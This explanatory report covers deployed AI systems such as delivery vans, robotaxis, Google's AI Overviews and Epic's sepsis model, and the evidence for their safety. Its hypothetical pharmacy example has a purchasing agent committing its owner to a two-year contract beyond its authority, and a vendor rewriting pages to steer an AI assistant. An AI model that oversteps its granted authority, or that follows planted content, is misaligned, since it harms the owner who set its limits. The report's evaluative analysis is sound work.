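# AI in search, delivery and commerce: how deployed systems fail and how their safety is assured

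## What changes when an AI system is put to use

Companies now use artificial intelligence to write answers above search results, drive taxis and delivery vans, steer drones, advise patients and their doctors, and buy and sell goods. These systems have been deployed, which means they work for real users or in real places, where their errors have consequences. Before deployment, the developer chooses the questions a chatbot gets and the streets a vehicle drives, and a wrong result has little effect beyond an entry in a log. After deployment, the developer no longer controls what users ask or what traffic the vehicle meets, and a wrong result can lose somebody money or harm their health.

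Developers test their systems before putting them to use, often at great length. But a good test score is direct evidence only about the cases in the test, and buyers and regulators want to know how the system will handle future cases. Assurance aims to close that gap by producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use matters because an AI summary that is accurate enough for choosing a film may be far too inaccurate for choosing a dose of medicine, so nobody can assure a summarization system in general, only for a particular use.

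### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained part of an AI system. It is a very large mathematical function that developers fit to data so that it turns an input (a camera image, a typed question) into an output (a steering command, a paragraph). People encounter a model only as part of a system, which also includes the sensors that feed it, the ordinary software around it, the staff who look after it and the users who act on its output.

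At a parcel depot in Foshan, in southern China, a courier loads parcels into a driverless van about the size of a golf cart, shuts its door and sends it off from a phone. The van travels three kilometres in regular traffic, passing traffic lights, a speed bump and a narrow lane, and reaches a neighbourhood parcel station about 20 minutes later, according to China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026). The depot says it saves about 30 percent on these short transfers. Models help the van interpret the road, but the safety of the trip also depends on who chose the route, whether the courier shut the door properly, the brakes, and what other drivers do when they meet a vehicle with nobody in it in a narrow lane.

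Neolix, the Beijing company that makes the van, deploys it with much more than a model. For night deliveries in Shenzhen, each van sends a live feed of 42 measurements to a municipal monitoring platform, and a separate detection system flags 17 categories of risk, including unexplained stops and missing cargo, as Neolix's chief executive explains in NDTV's *How China's Delivery Robots Are Learning To Tackle Night Shifts*. The city also installed anti-glare lighting and wrote a new emergency protocol. In a city without these measures, the same van would run the same model but be part of a different system.

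*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel at a congress of the automotive engineering body SAE, where specialists from industry and universities agreed that a highly capable algorithm does not guarantee a safe or useful product. In one of their examples, developers train a model on sharp simulated images, 1080 lines high, and then connect it to a real camera that delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. The combination fails, even though the model and the camera may each work well on their own. The paper reports professional opinion and offers no measurements, but it leads to sensible enough advice, which is to treat readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a working prototype.

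### Hazard, harm and distribution shift

A hazard is a state of a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, and harm is the injury, loss or damage itself. A wrong dose on a patient's screen is a hazard, and any injury from taking that dose is harm. The distinction is useful because it shows two ways to intervene. A developer can make wrong doses rarer, or a pharmacist can catch them before anyone takes them.

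An AI system can create a hazard even when all its parts work correctly. Suppose a driver cuts in front of a self-driving car. The car's sensors detect the move correctly, the software brakes hard, and the driver behind has no room to stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use cases like this to argue that testers must check a vehicle's parts for faults and also examine how it behaves among other road users. They define this kind of safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk". Some risk will therefore remain, and someone must decide how much is tolerable.

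Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and the cases it encounters in use. In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs, so a shift can introduce something new (the first snow) or only change the proportions (more wheelchair users than in the trial district). Shenzhen's night deliveries, which began in March 2026, are an example. After dark, more vehicles speed, pedestrians move less predictably and cameras work less well. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can also work poorly when there are oncoming headlights or reflections from wet surfaces. The city responded by restricting the delivery vans to approved corridors, in effect narrowing their operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an autonomous machine is meant to work.

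Not every failure comes from unfamiliar conditions. Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90 percent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is ordinary, so even a car that handled unusual situations badly would probably have most of its crashes in ordinary ones. Still, the figure casts doubt on the common belief that testers need only look for unusual cases.

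### How much is already in use

Search has by far the most users. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, had more than 1 billion. Both figures come from *I/O 2026*, the edited text of a speech by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026). Separate counts may soon mean little, because by October Google was merging both features with traditional search (The Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*).

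Numbers of this size change what a small error rate amounts to. Imagine that each of those 2.5 billion people read a single AI Overview a month, and that one summary in a million contained a dangerous mistake. That would put a dangerous mistake in front of 2,500 people every month, and yet a tester who checked ten thousand summaries would most likely find none. (Both rates are invented. Most users presumably read many more than one.)

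Small four-wheeled robots carry restaurant orders on American sidewalks. There seems to be no official count of them. The technology analyst Dan Ives put the number at roughly 5,000 in October 2026 and expected 8,000 within three years, in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). Companies run them in at least ten metropolitan areas.

China is well ahead in ground delivery, and its vehicles are larger. The State Post Bureau counted more than 6,000 autonomous delivery vehicles nationwide at the end of 2024. Xinhua's *Unmanned vehicle delivery expands across China* reports that Neolix alone had deployed over 10,000 by September 2025, and by autumn 2026 NDTV put the company's fleet at 27,000 vehicles in 300 cities across 15 countries. Neolix wants 50,000 in China by the end of 2026. These vans drive on the road, and those in Qingdao carry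 up to a tonne at up to 45 kilometres an hour, so a serious failure could do far more damage than a small delivery robot tipping over.

In September 2025, 432 autonomous vehicles in Shenzhen made 1.02 million deliveries, or nearly 80 a day each. By July 2026 the city's logistics firms had 837 vehicles on 2,890 routes, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026). More than 100 Chinese cities have opened some of their roads to such vehicles.

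The American company Zipline (2026) reported that it had made more than 2.5 million commercial drone deliveries by July, a million of them in the previous twelve months, and that about 70 percent of its flights were now in the United States. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had passed 1 million home deliveries by the same month, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

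Driverless taxis have the best-documented record of any autonomous machine in public places. Waymo, also part of Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by late October 2026 (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). Waymo says little about the size of its fleet, but a city-by-city estimate by Bloomberg adds up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest markets (reproduced in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). The biggest Chinese operator is Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu. According to a summary of Baidu's results (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, bringing its total to more than 390 million.

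Almost all of these counts come from the operators, who choose what to publish, but in California a state regulator collects and releases the data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the third-quarter release and found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September. Over the whole quarter, rides fell by 3 percent from the previous quarter while miles rose by 18 percent, to 33.3 million, because nearly half the miles had no passenger aboard. Exposure, the amount of use over which safety researchers count failures, therefore fell if measured in rides and rose if measured in miles, so a failure rate depends on which measure is used.

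### From "it passed its tests" to "it is safe to use"

Moving from the first of these statements to the second relies on at least six premises, although people often treat it as a single step. A hypothetical pharmacy in a hilly town illustrates what each premise adds. The pharmacy takes on three AI systems: a sidewalk robot that delivers prescriptions, a website assistant that answers customers' questions, and a purchasing agent, which is a program that orders stock by itself. All three passed their trials.

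1. The tests measure what matters. In the trial the robot reached the right address 99 times out of 100. Nobody recorded who opened the lid, so the score is silent on the danger that a pharmacist would worry about most, a neighbour's child taking the tablets.

2. The conditions of use resemble those tested. The trial took place in a dry June. In November wet leaves cover the steep pavements and it is dark by five, and the June score, though perfectly correct, is a poor guide to how the robot will manage.

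3. People and markets do not react to the system in ways that spoil it. Teenagers discover that the robot halts for anyone who stands in front of it, and they pen it in for fun. A seller of vitamins rewrites its web pages so that the assistant will recommend its brand. Bad weather would have come anyway, but these changes happen because the pharmacy deployed something worth exploiting.

4. The system pursues what its owner wants, within the authority it was given. The owner tells the purchasing agent to keep the shelves full at the lowest price. It commits the pharmacy to two years' supply of cough syrup, because the unit price is lower that way, and the owner never meant to let it sign anything longer than a month.

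5. People correct its errors in time. A pharmacist must approve each of the assistant's answers before a customer sees it. On a quiet afternoon that works. On Monday morning, with forty answers waiting and a queue at the counter, the pharmacist clicks "approve" forty times.

6. The record is long enough to reveal rare harm. The robot completes 1,000 deliveries and injures nobody. If its true rate were one injury in 20,000 deliveries, a clean first thousand would still come up about 95 times in 100, so the clean record can barely tell a robot with that rate from one that never hurts anybody.

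If all six hold, we can reasonably conclude that the system is acceptably safe for that use in that town. Engineers sometimes write out such an argument in full, with the evidence for every step, in a document called a safety case.

The argument is less certain than any one of its six premises. If someone is 90 percent sure of each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Real premises are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. A false premise also does not by itself make a system dangerous. The robot might cope well with wet leaves, but the pharmacy has no grounds yet for believing that it will.

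Strength in one premise can also partly make up for weakness in another. If a pharmacist really does read every answer, a weak test of the assistant is much less worrying. A long record of actual use could help even more, because it already includes the wet leaves and the teenagers, whether or not any tester thought of them. But such a record covers only the system as it was, in the places where it ran. Liu and colleagues reported that Waymo was open to the public in 10 American cities in early 2026, and Infobae put the number at 15 in October. In between, the company began carrying passengers in a new vehicle, the Ojai, with a new generation of its driving system, and it opened to the public in Denver in September. Years of driving older cars around Phoenix provide some evidence about how a newer one will handle a Colorado winter, but it is not obvious how much.

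## How AI search answers are made and how often they are wrong

The argument that a system is safe to use because it passed its tests assumes that the tests measure what matters. Published tests of one AI search product, Google's AI Overviews, measure different things, so their results can all be right even though they seem to conflict. In one test, 91 percent of Overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39 percent combined a correct answer with full support from their links. In another, 89 percent of the claims in Overviews agreed with the pages they cited.

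### From a question to an answer

Google's systems first determine whether to show an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the feature is designed for searches where AI-written text adds something to the ordinary results and where Google's systems have high confidence in the quality of the response. Google tries to keep Overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. Many searches produce no Overview, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. Users cannot turn the feature off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes a filter that lets them switch to plain web links after a search.

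If the search qualifies, the system retrieves pages from Google's index, the stored copy of the web that ordinary search also uses. It usually runs more searches than the one the user typed, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In a guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates related searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and the system runs them at the same time. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, Google still ranks pages in the old way, and the AI summary is a separate layer on top.

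A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the summary. A language model generates text from patterns it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies the model with retrieved pages so that it has current, specific material to summarise. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that, in Google's internal testing, Gemini 3 produced false information 28 percent of the time when it worked without search.

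Finally, the system attaches links to pages that should support the text. In May 2026, Budaraju's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* announced several changes to these links. One change, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*, places more links beside the words they support, which should make the text a little easier to check.

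Each of these steps can fail. In May 2024, the month Overviews launched in the United States, one suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea taken from an old joke on the forum site Reddit. The summary matched its source well enough, but no Overview should have relied on that source. Google calls a search for which the web offers little good material a "data void", and has since tried to keep Overviews from appearing on such searches. In other cases the system finds a good source but writes a wrong answer. When a later test included a question about the river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the system found the right tourism website, but the Overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

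Google describes the process only in outline. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that the company does not publish the criteria or thresholds for showing an Overview, so outsiders have to infer them by running thousands of searches. Outsiders also cannot see exactly which text Gemini receives. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, assumed that it receives the linked passages and the titles and addresses of their pages, but acknowledged that it may also use other parts of those pages, or pages that are not linked. A claim with no basis in the cited pages may therefore have a good basis elsewhere, but readers cannot find out whether it does.

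Google's 2025 account of the feature also mentions "major gains" in factuality without giving an error rate. Since June 2026, the *Publisher CR Notice* from the British competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has required Google to explain publicly how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI search features. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) adds that Google must explain how it monitors the accuracy of attribution. Google had argued during the proceedings that attributing too many sources could worsen the experience for users and reduce clicks, according to The Indian Express's *UK orders Google to improve AI search attribution, give publishers opt-out controls*. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* now explains to website owners how the company chooses links and checks responses.

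### Truth, claim fidelity, source quality and fitness

People who ask whether an AI answer is "accurate" may mean any of four properties. Truth is whether the answer agrees with the facts. It was at issue when a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Claim fidelity is whether the cited sources support the answer's statements. Source quality is how reliable those sources generally are, and fitness is whether the answer suits the user's situation.

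Suppose someone searches for the closing time of a pharmacy that shuts at six. If an Overview says six but links to two pages that never mention opening hours, the answer is true but has poor claim fidelity. Now suppose the pharmacy used to close at seven and hasn't updated its website. An Overview that repeats "seven" from the website has excellent claim fidelity and cites what would normally be the best source, but the answer is wrong, and a customer who relies on it may arrive after the pharmacy has closed.

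If a stranger's comment on a local forum happened to give the right closing time, an Overview based on it would be faithful to its source, but true only by luck. An Overview could also correctly say that the pharmacy closes at six, and link to an up-to-date page on the pharmacy's own site, when the customer needs a prescription and the dispensing counter closes at five. That answer passes the first three tests, but a customer who relied on it could arrive too late to get the prescription.

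Real Overviews show similar combinations. The Decoder describes one that had a good source but was neither faithful to it nor true. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the system found the right website, which lists Ma as a member, but the Overview stated that there was no record of his induction.

The four properties also differ in how easily a researcher can measure them. Checking claim fidelity only requires comparing two texts, so a computer can do it a hundred thousand times. Researchers can use published ratings of websites to measure source quality. Truth is harder to measure because the researcher must already know the right answer, and fitness is harder still because it depends on facts about the user that are not in the query. There is therefore more evidence about fidelity than about the other three, although a person acting on an answer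 usually cares more about truth and fitness.

### Checking the claims against their links

To test claim fidelity, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches over 40 days, from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Each day they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, in 19 subject categories, and ran them in a browser with no history.

Overviews appeared on 13.7 percent of these searches, or 7,583 in all. They appeared on 64.7 percent of searches that began with a question word (84 percent for "how") and on 9.5 percent of the others. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who ask full questions tend to know less about the topic and rely more on the answer. Google seems to be selective in its caution about sensitive subjects, since Overviews appeared on only 7.5 percent of political searches but on 26.6 percent of health searches.

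To check so many Overviews, the researchers used another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast. It first split each Overview into single factual claims. For example, it split a sentence giving the dates, city and venues of a sports event into one claim about the dates and city and another about the venues. Grok then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the Overview cited and put the claim into one of five categories.

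| Result of the comparison | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a source has that time for the 2025 ceremony) |
| Conflicting sources | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (another source has 2023) |
| Contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the source describes a flyby) |
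| No support found | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival (no cited page mentions AXS) |

Conflicts, contradictions and missing support together account for 11.0 percent of the claims. These claims aren't necessarily false, since a claim can lack support and still be true. AXS, for example, may well sell Coachella tickets. Contradictions are more worrying because the cited page is evidence against the claim, and readers who look only at the summary can't notice this. Many people do look only at the summary. Ortiz (2026), who reports on AI for a living, admits in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* to typing in questions and trusting whatever the AI produces.

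Unsupported claims clustered in certain Overviews. An average Overview contained about 13 claims, and 42 percent of Overviews had no unsupported ones. If unsupported claims had fallen at random, only about 22 percent of Overviews would have been free of them. Fewer than half the claims were supported in 205 Overviews, and 64 had no supported claims.

In its 2025 document, Google claims that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make up information, in the ways that other products based on language models might. Tests of other products give this claim some support. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which the sources failed to fully support between 50 and 90 percent of the models' statements. They also cite an earlier audit by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which ChatGPT Search confidently misattributed material in most of the cases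 tested. Those tests used different questions and scoring rules, so their results are only roughly comparable with the 11 percent figure for Overviews, which is still substantial.

Two people independently reviewed the claims Grok had extracted from 100 Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but Grok had missed another 273 facts, about one in six. The reviewers then examined 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. In the other two, Grok had overstated the support for the Overview's claim. The reviewers upheld all 60 reports of failure in the sample, which suggests that the failures Grok reported are generally real. The sample is weaker evidence about failures Grok may have missed, because it included only 20 of the nearly 83,000 claims in the "clear support" category.

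Other features of the method make Overviews look worse than they are. The researchers did not read social media pages or videos, although Overviews cited YouTube more often than any other site. If those pages and videos supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that linked to them, the 11.0 percent would fall to about 5.3 percent. The researchers also sometimes saved the cited pages hours or days after they captured the Overview. A temperature from Google's live weather data could therefore be correct when the Overview appeared but not match the saved weather page. This is probably why only 48 percent of claims in the climate category, which was largely weather searches, agreed with their sources.

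The sample also has limits. Sport accounted for 51 percent of the searches, and trending searches are unlike ordinary questions about boilers or taxes. All the searches came from one location in Virginia. Most importantly, Xu and colleagues did not check whether the Overviews' statements were true. An Overview that faithfully repeated a false statement from a cited page would have counted as a success.

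### Better sources do not guarantee better summaries

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited websites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several existing ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. Unvetted material from users, such as social media posts, made up 14 percent of the citations and 41 percent of the ordinary results.

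On this scale, the sources that Overviews cited were more credible than the first page of results as a whole. But few people read the whole first page, and the top one to three ordinary results were more credible than the sites that Overviews cited. The scale also covered only about 60 percent of the cited links and 49 percent of the ordinary ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers used another measure, based on which news sites link to one another. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which used a coarser rating, found that Overviews used less credible sources than traditional search.

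Nearly 30 percent of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. This is expected with query fan-out, because the extra searches bring in extra pages. Users therefore cannot judge an Overview's sources by glancing at the results below it. The sites missing from the first page were slightly more credible than the others.

The quality of an Overview's sources was largely unrelated to whether those sources supported its claims. This suggests that much of the problem arises after the pages are retrieved, when the model writes the summary or the system attaches the links, so Google probably could not reduce unsupported claims much by choosing better pages. A developer who tested only the quality of the retrieved pages could get an excellent score and learn almost nothing about whether the summaries matched them.

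### Checking the answers against known facts

The AI start-up Oumi ran the best-known accuracy test of Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It used OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 powered the Overviews, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*.

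A language model compared each Overview with the known answer and judged only whether it answered the question correctly. An Overview that gave the right year for a museum's opening would pass even if it put the museum on the wrong street. Oumi used a second model of its own to check the other claims against the linked passages. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 Overviews it could check this way, 39 percent were correct and had support for every claim, 52 percent were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9 percent were wrong.

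Oumi could compare the two models directly on only 158 questions. On these, the share of Overviews that were correct rose from 89 to 94 percent, and the share that were correct but made at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent. Webb's account gives the last two figures as shares of all 158 Overviews, although The Decoder and others reported them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the rise was from about 42 to 60 percent. With so few questions, each percentage could be off by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain so large an increase in correct answers with unsupported claims.

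The answers became both more accurate and harder to verify. Webb points to observations by others that models which reason at length before answering tend to hallucinate more. Another possible explanation is that a more knowledgeable model adds correct facts from its training that the linked pages lack. Support from the linked pages is only a weak sign that an answer is correct. The cited passages supported about half of the claims in Overviews with a wrong answer, compared with about two-thirds in Overviews with a correct one.

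Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the test had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The second complaint is a strong one. OpenAI made the set difficult by keeping only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in a preliminary screening, and intended it for models without internet access. The 9 percent error rate therefore applies to difficult trivia questions. Newspapers that multiplied it by Google's total traffic to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour had no good reason to think that ordinary searches fail as often.

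Webb replies to the objection about mistakes in SimpleQA that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of their original results on Google's preferred alternative, a corrected set with about a quarter of the questions. A 3-point difference would still matter when the total error rate is 9%. But neither objection weakens the comparison over time much, because Oumi asked the same questions in both rounds, so any mistakes in the answer key were present in both.

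Oumi's checking model also warrants some caution. Webb reports a human check of its verdicts on a sample of 25 correct Overviews, far fewer than Xu and colleagues reviewed, and Oumi sells tools for building such models. Oumi's results on claim fidelity look much worse than those of Xu and colleagues, but much of the gap comes from how the two teams counted.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
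| Searches | Trending topics | Hard factual questions |
| Overviews checked for support | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Average claims per Overview | 13 | 3 |
| Text used for checking | Full text of cited pages | Linked passages only |
| Claims without proper support | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with at least one such claim | 58% | 52–61% |

The failure rate per claim in Oumi's study is three times as high as in the other study, but the two nearly agree that more than half of Overviews contain something the links do not properly support. In the same data, 89 percent of claims have support and 58 percent of Overviews have a flaw, so a company could truthfully advertise the first figure and a critic could truthfully cite the second. Which figure matters depends on how someone uses the Overview. Someone who wants one date from it faces roughly the risk per claim, while a student who copies the whole thing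 into an essay faces the risk per Overview.

Even a careful test covers only a sample of what users see, because Overviews change constantly. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of identical searches made on different days. In 96 percent of pairs, Google either showed an Overview both times or showed none. But when both searches produced one, the wording was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases and the set of links in 0.24 percent. Oumi's two rounds and the searches by Xu and colleagues took place before Google changed its links in May 2026, so their figures describe earlier versions of the product.

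These findings don't show whether people would have done better without Overviews. As The Decoder points out, ordinary websites contain errors too, and Oumi did not measure how often users find the right answer from a traditional list of links. Google says that people who use Overviews are more satisfied with their results, but a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that Overviews reduced clicks to websites without improving users' reported satisfaction. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether users are correctly informed, since people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

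### Health answers

Health had the highest claim fidelity of any category in the study by Xu and colleagues, with about 94.8 percent of claims agreeing with their sources. The researchers suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to health, and Google does describe a higher bar for "Your Money or Your Life" searches, where the quality of information is critical. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from only 74 Overviews. The researchers also told Grok to leave out advice and instructions, because these are not factual claims that one can easily mark true or false. The figure would therefore cover a statement about what a medicine does but not a recommendation to take it, which may matter more to someone with a sick child.

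Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, came closer to testing fitness. They ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, taken from a public collection of real Bing searches. People, rather than a language model, judged nearly all aspects of the answers. Overviews appeared on 84 percent of these searches, far more often than in the health category of the other study, presumably because Hu and colleagues focused on fully worded questions.

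Google sometimes also shows a featured snippet, an older type of box that quotes a single web page. The AI answer and the snippet appeared together on 22 percent of the searches (roughly 330), and they were inconsistent in a third of those cases. In the passages that Google had highlighted, the inconsistency rate was 41 percent. Comparing the two can reveal errors without first establishing the facts, because contradictory answers cannot both be right. However, it cannot identify which answer is wrong, and it misses any error they share.

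The reviewers judged 97 percent of Overviews relevant to the search, but found a medical safeguard, such as advice to consult a doctor, in only 11 percent. Google promises in its 2025 document that for many searches about health or money, Overviews will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. The 11 percent figure does not prove that Google broke this promise, because some questions, such as when babies start to smile, hardly need a warning. But it is low for a subject in which so many answers depend on the stage of pregnancy, the baby's age or the mother's other conditions.

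Hu and colleagues found the sources less credible than Xu and colleagues did. They assessed the most frequently cited sites by hand and found that those of low or medium credibility received nearly half the citations from Overviews and snippets. A general rating of news sites may be too imprecise for medical questions. Hu and colleagues found no evidence that the wording of a question swayed the answers in Overviews, as they had feared it would. Such an effect could alarm a worried parent who asks whether a food is unsafe in pregnancy and reassure a more relaxed one who asks whether it is safe.

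The consequences depend on what people do with the answers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 85 percent of pregnant women had used Google for information about their pregnancy. More than 80 percent said what they found online had at least a medium influence on their decisions, but only 42 percent reported checking it with a doctor. Before answering, a doctor or midwife can ask how many weeks pregnant a woman is and what medicines she takes. The search terms are usually the only information about her that an Overview can use, so an answer that is true, well sourced and faithful to its links can still be wrong for her.

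## Why good test results may not carry over to use, with evidence from medicine

The second premise in the argument from testing to safety is that a system will be used in conditions similar to those in which it was tested. Medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens when the conditions differ, because hospitals record patients' outcomes and researchers can compare those records with an AI system's output.

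### How the mix of cases changes the result

An average error rate is a weighted sum over the kinds of case that a system meets:

average error = (share of kind 1 × error rate on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × error rate on kind 2) + …

Suppose a system that reads photographs of the eye gets 4 percent of sharp pictures wrong and 30 percent of dim ones. If 95 percent of the test pictures are sharp, its average error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30%, or 5.3 percent. In a clinic with a badly lit room, where 40 percent of the pictures are dim, the average is 0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 30%, or 14.4 percent. The average rises only because more of the pictures are dim, since the system's error rate on each kind of picture stays the same.

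A clinic that knows its own mix of cases can calculate this effect in advance if the developer published separate results for each kind of case. The error rates for each kind can also change, for instance if the clinic uses a different camera, and nobody can calculate that change from the old results.

A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 patients a test that scores 90 percent on both. If 20 percent of them are ill, 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones test positive, so 180 of the 260 positive results (69 percent) are correct. If only 2 percent are ill, 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones test positive, so only 18 of the 116 positive results (about 16 percent) are correct.

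The average error is 10 percent in both cases, because the test is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients. A developer who tracked only that figure would notice no change, but nurses in the second hospital would find that about five in six alarms were false.

### Different patients and different records

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

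*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18 percent of stays, yet missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. It caught only 183 patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning is most useful.

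Some of the gap came from how Epic identified sepsis in the records. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal one and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The case is therefore partly a failure of the first premise, that the tests measure what matters. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from that failure and how much came from testing the model on new patients.

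Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65, but results varied between hospitals much more than chance would explain. The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the new mix of patients as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is overstretched.

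In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at all four. For comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

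| Site | Patients with sepsis | Area under the curve | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The model was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but its alerts were right more often in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common. If its error rates in Oregon had matched those at MetroHealth, about half of its Oregon alerts would have been right. But the error rates differed too, probably because the Michigan and Oregon hospitals treat more complicated patients, many of whom develop sepsis after admission. The score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that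 copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. The results also depend on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an area under the curve of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual scores, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

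### Different working conditions

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Google built a system that detects it in photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with few resources could deliver.

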